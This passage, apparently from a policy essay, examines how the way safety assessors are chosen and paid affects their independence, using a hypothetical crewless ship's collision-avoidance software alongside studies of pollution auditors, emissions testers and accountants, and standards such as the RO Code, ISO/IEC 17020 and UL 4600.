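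Under EU railway law, a company may choose the national safety authority as its assessor if the authority has to authorize the change anyway and offers the service. The European Commission wanted to reduce double checking, undue cost and delay. The authority's assessors must be "demonstrably independent" of its other functions, since the authority would otherwise be reviewing its own work.

A regulator that commissions assessments faces budget limits and political pressure. The fees it charges may need approval from a ministry that also promotes the industry. If they don't cover a long investigation, the easiest way to save money is to narrow the assessor's brief. A minister who has announced the country's first crewless ship would not want a report that delays it. An assessor that depends on the regulator for repeat work has reason to consider such preferences, just as it would consider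 a company's if the company were paying.

Paying assessors from a common fund and assigning them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, means a favorable finding no longer helps them win the next job. Assessors are still tempted to do too little, because a fixed fee is the same however careful the assessment. The companies that pay into the fund may also lobby to keep the fee low. Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable assessors. It is easy with hundreds of environmental auditors, but few firms can judge collision avoidance software, and a lottery among them would often pick one with ties to the supplier or one that knows radar but not machine learning.

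Insurers have paid for ship assessment before. In 1760, underwriters and merchants in London founded what became Lloyd's Register to learn the condition of the ships they were insuring and chartering. An insurer is a useful choice to pay the assessor because it loses money if the finding is too favorable. But it only cares about the losses it covers, and it may insure a dangerous ship if the premium is high enough. The *Petrel*'s insurer might accept a risk to the fishing boats that the boats' crews would reject.

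The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is publicly funded, so it depends on the government's priorities. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on the auditing of AI companies, depends on donors. Reassuring findings may disappoint donors who give because they think a technology is dangerous, so their funding could bias an assessor toward alarm. These donors may also move on to another cause before the assessor has built up the expertise it needs.

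### The case for making the company pay

The company expects to profit from the *Petrel*, so it seems fair that the company, rather than taxpayers, should pay to find out whether the ship is safe. Who pays also affects design. James and his colleagues found that designers of uncrewed vessels had not considered the cost of verification, particularly for software, and that machine learning raises this cost significantly. A company that pays for verification has a reason to build a system that is easier to check, whereas state funding would give the largest subsidy to the most opaque designs.

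Company payment also gives the assessment access to expertise that many governments lack. When James and his colleagues examined uncrewed vessels, they found collision avoidance algorithms developed without proper input from skilled navigators, and software that its makers might have tested only in good weather with sensors in good condition. These examples come from the society itself, which has an interest in showing that its work is useful. Still, assessors working for paying clients found these faults, which are serious and of the kind that worries the *Petrel*'s assessor.

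Small flag states benefit most from this. A ship may seldom or never visit the country where it is registered, so the flag state needs surveyors wherever the ship is. ClassNK, the Japanese society, has 130 surveyor offices in 58 countries, according to Naftika Chronika's *ClassNK shaping class for the future* (2025). A country with a small maritime administration couldn't build such a network, and the owners' fees already support this one.

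The remaining argument for letting a company hire its own assessor is speed. The company can do so as soon as it has a first design, without waiting for a government to find money and run a tender.

The main argument against developers paying their own assessors is that the assessor depends on the party it is judging, which also sets the brief, sees the report first and controls the assessor's future work. Another objection is that assurance can be expensive for individual companies, as Lloyd's Register acknowledges. A small developer may have to buy a narrower assessment than a large competitor with an equally risky ship.

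Much of the case for making the company pay, however, does not support letting it choose the assessor. If the flag state picked the firm and passed on the bill, the *Petrel*'s owner would bear the same cost and have the same reason to build software that is easy to verify. The flag state could also hire the same classification society, with the same experts and offices. Only speed clearly favors letting the company choose, and a flag state could reduce the delay by keeping assessors under contract. A small administration would still have to judge which firms are competent, but it already must do that when it authorizes recognized organizations.

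### Flag states compete for ships

A flag state that chooses the assessor may not want a candid answer, because it has commercial interests of its own. Many countries register ships whose owners have no other connection with them, and earn registration fees and annual tonnage taxes from doing so. Three of these countries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers. Registers advertise to owners, and some offer discounts for new ships or whole fleets.

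A register that appointed a demanding assessor for the *Petrel* would risk losing the ship to another register with an easier process. As with the classification societies, the fee for one small ship hardly matters, but the owner may have a fleet, and the first register to approve crewless ships may attract more of them. Assessors also know what their government clients need. James and his colleagues say their certification of uncrewed vessels helps flag states issue exemptions from existing law. A flag state eager to grant an exemption needs a convincing safety argument, and might well choose the assessor most likely to provide one.

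Registers also compete on quality. Port states inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor safety record, and delays in port cost owners money, so a reputable flag is worth paying for. This pressure works reasonably well for conventional ships, which have a long record of inspections and detentions. Crewless ships have almost no such record yet, so a register could be lenient with them for years before its own safety record suffered.

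The port state on the *Petrel*'s route earns nothing from the ship's registration. It could require an assessment by a firm it had chosen or approved before letting the ship enter its waters. The owner could not avoid that requirement by changing flag, because the ship would still have to enter the same port.

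## Does it change the findings when the assessed company pays?

An assessor that wants to keep its client has to weigh that business against the risks of clearing a dangerous system, such as being sued or losing government authorizations. A small payoff model, with figures invented for illustration, helps show when the fear of losing the client outweighs those risks.

### The assessor's choice as a calculation

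Suppose the *Petrel*'s assessor believes that the ship falls slightly short of acceptable safety. If the firm refuses to clear the ship, it loses future business worth V with probability q. If it clears the ship, someone discovers the false pass with probability p, and the discovery costs the firm L. A firm that cares only about money refuses if

pL > qV

Let V be $2 million. A ship the size of the *Petrel* would never bring in that much by itself, but the supplier may need an assessor for every ship it equips. Let q be 0.5, p be 0.02 and L be $20 million. Clearing the ship then has an expected cost of $0.4 million, while refusing has an expected cost of $1 million, so the firm clears it.

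| Change | Expected cost of clearing the ship (pL) | Expected cost of refusing (qV) | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | Clear |
| Flag state appoints and pays, and q falls to 0.1 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | Refuse |
| Re-checks raise p to 0.1 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Refuse |
| Heavier liability raises L to $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | Refuse |

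If only one quantity changes, refusing becomes cheaper than clearing the ship when q falls below 0.2, p exceeds 0.05 or L exceeds $50 million. Smaller changes can have the same effect in combination. Neither cutting q to 0.3 nor raising p to 0.04 is enough alone, but with both changes, clearing the ship costs $0.8 million and refusing costs $0.6 million.

The source of the fee affects the inequality only through q and V. If the flag state paid for the assessment but the supplier went on hiring the same firm for other projects, the firm would have almost as much to lose as before. A company could pay for the assessment and gain little influence if the flag state chose the firm and the firm did no other work for the company or its supplier.

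Removing the commercial pressure completely (q = 0) can make the firm too cautious. A wrong refusal then costs it nothing in this calculation, so any chance of discovery makes refusing cheaper than approving, even for a ship that is probably safe. Raising L, which depends partly on whether courts hold assessors liable, also pushes the firm towards refusing.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on real assessors comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

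Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

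The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the new arrangement had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

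Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found only 41 percent within it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

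Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but did not disappear. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, while the re-checks found 14 percent there.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as compliant at a plant it had been assigned by lot than at a plant that had hired it, so the difference can't be explained by the new arrangement attracting more honest firms alone.

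Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under half the limit. Honest reports therefore led plants to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to act. The *Petrel*'s flag state can disregard the verifier's findings, so a more honest verifier might not help the fishing boats.

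### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show whether the source of payment mattered by itself. Every plant in the new arrangement had a randomly assigned assessor, payment from a central fund, a higher fee and re-checks. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the effect can be attributed only to the four combined.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, give weaker evidence about the separate parts of the new arrangement. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new arrangement, relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants that had hired them directly, perhaps because they now thought they could be re-checked there too. Both comparisons suggest that checking and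 rewarding accuracy matters, but they do not isolate the effect of where the auditors' pay came from.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without random assignment, auditors can still win work through a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally re-checks their results. If no one re-checks the results, an auditor can keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and report as before. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit. In the payoff model, assignment lowered q and re-checks raised p. The higher fee may have raised L, since an auditor dropped from the scheme had more to lose.

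To reproduce the result, a flag state would therefore have to appoint the assessor, pay enough for thorough work and have someone check that work. Paying the assessor from a public fund while the *Petrel*'s owner still picked the firm would leave out most of what the researchers changed. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test what happens when assessed companies contribute to a fund and can lobby over its fees.

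The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call those figures tentative. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Payment without a change of auditor

Global brands have their suppliers' factories audited for problems such as blocked emergency exits and child labor, and sometimes the factory pays instead of the brand. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all done by one large auditing firm. It found that auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations (5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than in other audits of the same factory.

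The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews suggested that this decision didn't depend on the factory's record. That makes it less likely that the factories that paid just happened to have fewer violations. However, the payer wasn't assigned at random. Nobody re-inspected the factories either, so the researchers could count the violations that auditors reported but not those they missed.

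The effect is modest compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. Still, 8 percent is about one violation in twelve, and on the *Petrel* the missing one could be the late turn near fishing boats. How much the effect matters depends largely on whether assessors under pressure drop trivial findings or ones that are expensive to fix, and the average number of violations doesn't show which they drop.

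Auditors also reported 4 percent fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after the researchers accounted for factories' tendency to improve between audits. An assessor of autonomous ships may follow the same software through many versions, long enough to get used to its weaknesses. Replacing the assessor regularly would help but would waste knowledge that takes months to acquire. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive.

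### Competition for the customer

If a client can easily go elsewhere, q is high. The effect on findings can be measured almost directly in New York State's vehicle emissions tests, which private garages and dealers carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by letting their cars pass.

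*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this increase meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising until a facility had about six rivals nearby.

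Busy neighborhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the researchers looked for patterns that only competition would explain. Facilities that tested only their own organization's fleet, such as those run by utilities and city governments, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other facilities were close. Nearby rivals also did not affect the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch facilities. Newly opened facilities, which needed customers most, reacted more strongly to rivals than established ones.

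The results for cars built before 2001 are the most relevant to autonomous systems, because the test rules for those cars left garages more room to manipulate the result. Each additional competing garage raised these cars' pass rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. For newer cars, which faced a stricter rule, the effect was close to zero. Competition therefore made garages more lenient mainly where the test left them some discretion, and the *Petrel*'s assessor has far more discretion than a garage with a diagnostic computer.

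The same data allow a rough estimate of qV for a garage. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and about 42 percent of all cars returned, so a failure lowered the garage's chance of keeping the customer by roughly 5 percentage points. Bennett and colleagues cite service and repair costs of about $2,200 a year for one popular model, with a gross margin of about half. If a customer who tests the car elsewhere also has it repaired elsewhere, failing it costs the garage an expected $50 or so in the next year, which is two to five times the fee for the test.

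Garages kept becoming more lenient after the third rival arrived, which is some reason to doubt that a market with four large ship classification societies protects their independence. But passing one polluting car does little harm to a garage's reputation, whereas certifying a ship that then sinks may damage a society's reputation for decades. Duflo and colleagues think that concentrated markets give auditors a better reason to protect their reputations, but point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without public oversight.

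### Bias without bad faith

In the payoff model, the assessor knowingly clears a ship that falls short. Many assessors would never do that, but they may still reach a convenient conclusion and believe it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the rest to imagine working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

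No money depended on the answers, and the auditors had reason to watch for bias, because the consent form mentioned it and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. An imaginary client still moved approvals by 8 points. The auditors' own valuations also favored the client, but that difference was not statistically significant.

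In a second experiment, 112 people in groups of four negotiated the sale of a company that experts had valued at $14 million. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents also gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it came close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, although both had the same documents.

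Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for a reward from their client afterwards, as a firm hopes for its next contract. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. But with only about 19 agents in each pay group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents also had little idea how far their role had swayed them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

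The participants were students and other volunteers who played a role for about an hour, and negotiating agents are supposed to take sides, while safety assessors are not. But the finding about professional auditors supports the same conclusion, and it complicates the remedies in the payoff model. A larger L can deter an assessor who knowingly clears a bad ship, but it has much less effect on one who sincerely thinks that the *Petrel* turns early enough. A flat fee wouldn't remove the bias either, if the bias comes from working for one side.

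When the flag state appoints the assessor, the assessor has reason to please the state instead of the company. That helps if the state wants to know whether the ship is safe, but if it is keen to approve the ship, the assessor would still be under pressure to give a favorable finding.

### Port inspections and changes of class

In shipping, port inspections serve as a re-check because the owner does not choose the inspecting officers. In German ports, these officers carry out between 1,000 and 1,300 inspections a year, find deficiencies on about half of the ships and detain about 4 percent, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean a surveyor was lenient, because equipment also breaks between surveys.

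Port authorities turn these results into public rankings. The shipping magazine Hansa (2020) reports that the Paris MoU, the port inspection agreement for Europe and the North Atlantic, publishes performance lists for both flag states and recognized organizations. Its flag list is based on three years of inspections and detentions. Of the 70 flags on the list for 2019, 41 were in the best category (white), 16 in the middle, and 13 in the worst (black).

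In the Asia-Pacific figures, the tenfold gap in detention rates between DNV and a much smaller organization suggests that recognized organizations differ a good deal. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which uses monthly data from the European and Asia-Pacific agreements for 2010 to 2021, also lists class and flag among the institutional factors connected with detentions. But the differences can't be due to who pays, because shipowners pay all of these organizations.

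Isolating the effect of payment would require similar ships that government surveyors had certified at public expense, and those are hard to find. In *A study on the oversight scheme over recognized organizations*, Park (2012) found that 112 of IMO's 170 member states had delegated statutory work to recognized organizations. The largest of these flags accounted for 68 percent of the world fleet. A comparison with the remaining states would probably reflect differences in their ships and trades more than in their surveyors.

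There is better evidence that owners of ships in poor condition switch flags and classification societies. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 vessels over six years of port inspections. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to switch, and ships that had switched before were more likely to do so again.

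This pattern would appear if owners were shopping for a lenient assessor, but other explanations also fit. Cariou and Wolff were interested in a slightly different motive. Port authorities use a ship's flag and class to decide which vessels to inspect, so an owner may switch to attract less attention from inspectors, even if the new surveyor is no more lenient. A worn-out ship is also more likely to be up for sale, and the buyer may prefer a different flag and society. Or the old society may have lost patience and dropped the ship. Inspection records alone can't separate these motives. Whatever the reason, a society is most likely to lose the ships in the worst condition, so its q may be highest where a strict survey is most needed.

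Detection seems to change what owners do. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 and found that the number of deficiencies fell by 63 percent from one inspection of a ship to the next. Part of that fall may be chance, since a ship inspected at its worst will usually look better next time. An officer who boards the *Petrel* in port can find a corroded valve or an expired certificate, but cannot see how the software behaves among six fishing boats at night.

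### From a pollution reading to a safety case

The assessors in these studies checked wastewater, exhaust, factories, company accounts and conventional ships. None assessed an autonomous system, so the results don't automatically apply to the *Petrel*. The case for applying them is weakest on checking the assessor's findings, which mattered most in Gujarat. The engineering colleges there could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later and know roughly what the auditor should have found.

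Part of a safety case can be re-checked in a similar way. A second firm could rerun the *Petrel*'s simulations on the same software version and see whether the recorded distances match. It could also check that the assessor had opened the test reports and included the cases with several fishing boats. These checks would catch an assessor who made up results or skipped work, which was much of the problem in Gujarat.

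They would not catch an assessor who did all the work and then judged too leniently. Two honest engineers may disagree about whether the *Petrel* turns early enough, or whether the simulated fishermen behave like real ones. If the second firm is stricter than the first, that alone doesn't show which of them is biased. A regulator that paid assessors for agreeing with the re-check, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would teach them to predict the second firm's opinion.

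Accidents are a poor substitute for re-measurement. If a crewed ship had one collision in 10,000 crossings (an invented figure) and the *Petrel* were twice as dangerous, the *Petrel* would still have an 86 percent chance of completing its first year without a collision, at two crossings a day. Over 20 years it would almost certainly have at least one, but a ship that was as safe as it should be would also have a 77 percent chance of that. A single collision is therefore weak evidence that the assessor was wrong, and by then the supplier will have replaced the software many times. For this kind of error, p is probably small.

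Researchers also can't expect to find the bias by comparing approval rates. Suppose assessors paid by companies cleared 29 percent of doubtful ships and those paid by flag states cleared 21 percent, the same gap as among the accountants. A researcher would need about 450 verdicts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. There won't be that many verdicts on crewless ships for a long time.

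But Gujarat was probably an extreme case. Plants bought audits for less than the cost of the measurements, and the regulator hardly read the reports because it didn't trust them. A large classification society has more to lose if a falsehood is exposed. The factory auditors also worked for a large international firm, and the effect of payment on their findings was 8 percent. These figures don't give a reliable estimate of the effect on assessments of autonomous ships.

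Assessors of autonomous ships are probably more lenient when the company they assess chooses and pays them. Garages became more lenient where the rules gave them discretion, new entrants reacted most strongly to competition, and experienced accountants favored an imaginary client when the standards were unclear. Autonomous ship assessment also has vague standards, and its market is young, with firms still looking for customers.

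Researchers could test this without knowing the correct finding for any ship. Moore and his colleagues didn't need correct verdicts on their five cases because they gave everyone the same documents and changed only the client. Researchers could do the same with the *Petrel*'s safety case by giving it to a group of qualified assessors, half of whom would believe that the supplier had hired them and half that the port state had.

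## What rules keep an assessor independent, and where do they fail?

Regulators and standards bodies try to limit an assessor's bias with rules on what else it may do, own or earn. Four sets of rules are most relevant to the *Petrel* and similar systems. Classification societies and other organizations that certify ships for flag states must follow IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013). ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, and EU law applies it to railway assessors. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electronic systems in cars, and UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles.

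| Rule | Threat it answers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No part in designing or making the system | The assessor would be judging its own work | All four, though ISO 26262 allows a colleague of the designer |
| No advice to a client whose system the assessor will judge | The assessor would defend its advice, or go easy in order to sell more | UL 4600's ban on a role in development; EU railway guidance |
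| Limit on revenue from one client | Fear of losing that client | RO Code |
| No pay that depends on results | An inspector would gain personally from a particular finding | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Ties that others don't know about | UL 4600 |
| Separate management | A superior who wants the system approved | ISO 26262, UL 4600, ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Accreditation by an outside body | An assessor that only calls itself independent | EU railways; UL 4600 for life-critical systems |
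| Rotation | Long familiarity with a client | Pollution audits in Gujarat |

Rotation by itself seems to achieve little. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, since the plant also chose the next firm.

### The RO Code's rule on revenue

The first two parts of the RO Code have been mandatory since January 2015. Under section 2.3, a recognized organization and its surveyors may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what they certify, or represent anyone who does. They must also avoid any activity that may conflict with their independence of judgment. The same section says the organization "shall not be substantially dependent on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue". Under section 2.4, staff must be free from pressures that might affect their judgment, and the organization must have procedures to keep outsiders from influencing its results.

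IMO set no percentage for substantial dependence and did not define "enterprise". The rule hardly constrains a large classification society. The owner of 50 large ships in the earlier estimate would provide about 3 percent of the revenue of Bureau Veritas's marine and offshore division, and would need roughly 175 such ships to reach 10 percent.

The rule is more likely to affect small organizations. If one owner had 40 of the 200 ships that a small society certified, the owner might pay a fifth of the society's fees. Flag states could disagree about whether that share is substantial, and the Code would support either view.

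A limit that applies to the whole organization can't detect pressure on one part of it either. Suppose a society as large as the Bureau Veritas division had a team for autonomous ships that earned €2 million a year, €1.2 million of it from the *Petrel*'s supplier. The supplier would account for 0.2 percent of the society's revenue but 60 percent of the team's. The engineers who judge the collision avoidance would work in that team, and some of their jobs might depend on keeping the supplier as a client.

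How a flag state counts clients also matters. Shipowners often put each ship in a separate company, so one fleet can look like dozens of small customers. A single project may also involve several clients who all want approval. If the shipyard, the owner and the software supplier each provided 10 percent of a small society's revenue, refusing one ship could put 30 percent at risk, even though no single enterprise dominated.

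Even a society with thousands of small clients depends on the shipping industry as a whole, and the rule does not address that. This dependence probably affects a society's general requirements more than its findings on individual ships. If a society refuses to certify the *Petrel*, its other clients lose nothing, and some of them may compete with the *Petrel*'s owner. But if it required expensive trials in crowded water for every crewless ship, every client planning one would have the same reason to object.

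The RO Code does not cover the *Petrel*'s current assessor. It governs organizations that certify or survey ships on a flag state's behalf, and the engineering firm has no authority to do so.

### Societies that write the rules, advise and certify

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does not treat it as a conflict of interest for an assessor to certify ships partly against rules the assessor wrote. Its RO Code requires these assessors, called recognized organizations, to publish their own rules for the design, construction and certification of ships, and to do enough research to keep them up to date.

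A classification society that also advises on autonomy has a third role. Suppose the society's rule for collision avoidance requires 5,000 simulated encounters but doesn't mention groups of fishing boats, and its advisers help the *Petrel*'s supplier pass them. A surveyor from the same society who then asked for simulations with fishing boats would be criticizing both the society's rule and the advice the supplier had just bought.

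The RO Code's list of forbidden roles does not include adviser. A flag state could argue that giving advice may conflict with independent judgment, and the classification society could answer that it only explains requirements and designs nothing. Section 2.4 gives clients some protection by requiring that all potential customers have access to statutory services without "undue financial or other conditions". A society presumably could not require a client to buy its advice in order to get a certificate, but it may sell both.

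In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman applies a stricter rule to autonomous vehicles. Outside consultants can either help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but a team that does both is no longer independent.

A society can reply that different people do the surveying and the advisory work, and that they report to different managers. This keeps surveyors from judging their own advice, but both groups have the same employer, which may lose advisory work if a surveyor is strict.

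The classification society can also argue that it has a reputation to protect, but that argument is stronger for hulls than for software. Investigators can often establish what a surveyor should have seen when a hull cracks, but a single collision is weak evidence that an assessor misjudged the software.

The remaining defense is flag states' oversight of the societies. The RO Code provides for a vertical contract audit, in which an auditor follows one job closely and may watch a survey in progress. Of the Code's controls, this most resembles the re-checks in Gujarat. But the auditor checks that the surveyor applied the relevant requirements correctly, so a survey could pass even if those requirements left out fishing boats.

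Flag states can largely decide how much to do beyond that, because the third part of the Code, on oversight, is only a recommendation. A flag state must not authorize an organization to do work beyond its capabilities, and an appendix lists the areas to consider. The list adopted in 2013 has technical modules for hull structure, machinery, stability, fire protection, radio and several other subjects, but none for software.

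The arrangement behind UL 4600 separates these roles somewhat better. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories issues the standard but doesn't sell assessments against it. A related for-profit company, UL, does. In 2021 UL belonged to the panel that votes on the standard, along with vehicle developers, consumer advocates, academics and government officials. It had a say in the rules but didn't control them, and developers could use a different assessor.

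### Types of inspection body

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 had three categories of independence. Type A was an outside body with no stake in what it inspected. Type B was an in-house unit that inspected only for its parent organization. Type C could belong to an organization that also designed or supplied the same kind of item, provided it kept the two activities apart. A new edition, published in March 2026, has only two categories, type A and "type non-A", which European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026) describes as the main change. Inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

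NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, explains that a type A body may have no part in the design, manufacture, supply, ownership, use or maintenance of the item or of "similar competitive items". A firm that made rival navigation software could not inspect the *Petrel* as a type A body, because it would profit if the *Petrel*'s software failed. The type A requirements also rule out shared owners or directors if they could influence the outcome.

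NATA adds that a type A body must be independent of purchasers and regulators, so a flag state's own inspectors might not qualify. That is reasonable, given how much some flag states want to attract ships.

The type non-A requirements cover all other inspection bodies. The organization must separate inspection from its other work, and the person who designs or maintains an item may not also inspect it unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows this and the results do not suffer. An accredited inspection body may therefore be a wholly outside firm or a department of the supplier. With only two categories, the non-A label no longer distinguishes an in-house unit from a company that sells both design and inspection.

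Both types must keep checking for threats to their impartiality, including those from staff relationships, and show how they eliminate or minimize those threats. They also must not pay inspectors in a way that influences results. A fixed salary satisfies this rule even if the inspector's employer would lose its largest client over a bad report. The independence requirements don't limit how much revenue can come from one client. But a type A body cannot have any link that lets a manufacturer influence the outcome, and a flag state could argue that providing most of the body's income is such a link.

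The standard's confidentiality rule can work against the purpose of an independent assessment. The inspection body must keep what it learns or produces confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. If the *Petrel*'s owner replaced its assessor, the first firm would normally need the owner's consent to tell the second about the late turns near fishing boats.

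### Who checks that the assessor is independent?

Annex II of the European Commission's railway regulation requires assessors to meet all of ISO/IEC 17020 and also to be competent in risk management, the relevant parts of the railway, and safety and quality management. A national accreditation body, or another body designated by the state, must confirm that assessors meet these requirements, and can later restrict or withdraw its approval. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the national accreditation body.

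Jovicic compares this with the older European standards for railway signaling, which also call for an independent and competent assessor but don't require the assessor to prove its independence or competence. The same rule on independence can therefore be much weaker where nobody checks compliance. If a company does not need other countries to recognize its assessment, the national authority may relax some of the EU requirements, but not those on competence, independence or impartiality.

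Even a detailed rule is open to interpretation. Jovicic says the assessor must not give advice or solutions, but the regulation calls for "recommendations" in the assessor's report. The two are compatible if the assessor recommends further evidence rather than a particular fix.

ISO 26262 allows a company's own staff to do the check and defines four levels of independence, I0 to I3. In Koopman's summary, I0 and I1 call for someone other than the person who produced the work. I2 requires someone from a different team, and I3 requires someone from a different department. At the *Petrel*'s supplier, a second programmer on the collision avoidance team could meet I1, an engineer from the radar team might meet I2, and the quality department could meet I3.

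Koopman objects that these levels assume a traditional carmaker with reasonably healthy management. At a startup, everyone up to the chief executive may need the product to launch on time because the next round of funding depends on it. An assessor in another department could meet I3 and still hold a few million dollars in stock options that would become worthless if the launch failed.

UL 4600 covers more of these problems. According to Koopman, it requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must not have taken part in development, and their managers must be sufficiently independent of the design team's managers. For life-critical systems, an outside organization accredited to evaluate assessors must also confirm the assessor's independence. Since the assessor can be an employee, that organization would need to ask about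 stock options and bonuses as well as the organization chart.

Disclosure is less useful if its only readers also want approval. Outsiders who see the conformance report learn how far the developer met the standard, but not what the safety case contains. People also underestimate their own bias, as the negotiating agents did in the experiment described earlier, so a list of shareholdings, past jobs and fees is more informative than an assessor's statement that none of them affected the finding.

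### When the experts are not independent

Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond their duty to use sound professional judgment. Few assessors would fully meet this definition. A firm that hopes for another contract from the *Petrel*'s supplier has such an incentive, and so does an official whose minister has promised a crewless ship.

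Koopman includes competence in his definition of independence because technical experts can easily tell a story that a less expert reviewer cannot challenge. Even without financial ties to the developer, such a reviewer may depend on it to explain the evidence. Koopman's example is a review board for a machine learning system whose members know operations and system safety well but little about machine learning.

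Assessing the *Petrel* takes knowledge of both seamanship and machine learning. A retired ship's master would recognize a dangerously late turn but might not know whether software that handled 5,000 simulated encounters will handle the next one. A machine learning engineer might spot gaps in the test data but not realize that a fishing boat with its nets out can't move aside quickly. Koopman therefore wants the assessment team as a whole to cover every relevant subject.

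For a new technology, most people with the right knowledge gained it by building the systems. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 engineers in the region understand collision avoidance software well. If 28 work for suppliers and another seven have advised the *Petrel*'s supplier or own shares in it, only five remain. A strict rule on past ties might exclude some of them too, and a flag state might then have to appoint someone who knows less.

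Jovicic accepts this trade-off for railways. Where a field has few technical experts, he writes, competence may be preferred to full independence, so the rules allow assessors with the weakest kind of independence. This is sensible if the main danger is that an assessor will miss a fault, but riskier if the main danger is leniency, which a regulator without its own experts can't easily detect in a knowledgeable assessor.

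One compromise is to let an expert with ties to the industry run the analysis while someone without such ties draws the conclusions. EU railway assessors may bring in outside specialists, but they remain responsible for the result and need accreditation for any area of competence they subcontract. But the regulation does not specify which engineering disciplines, such as software or human factors, each area requires, so an accreditation body would have to decide how much machine learning an assessor needs to know.

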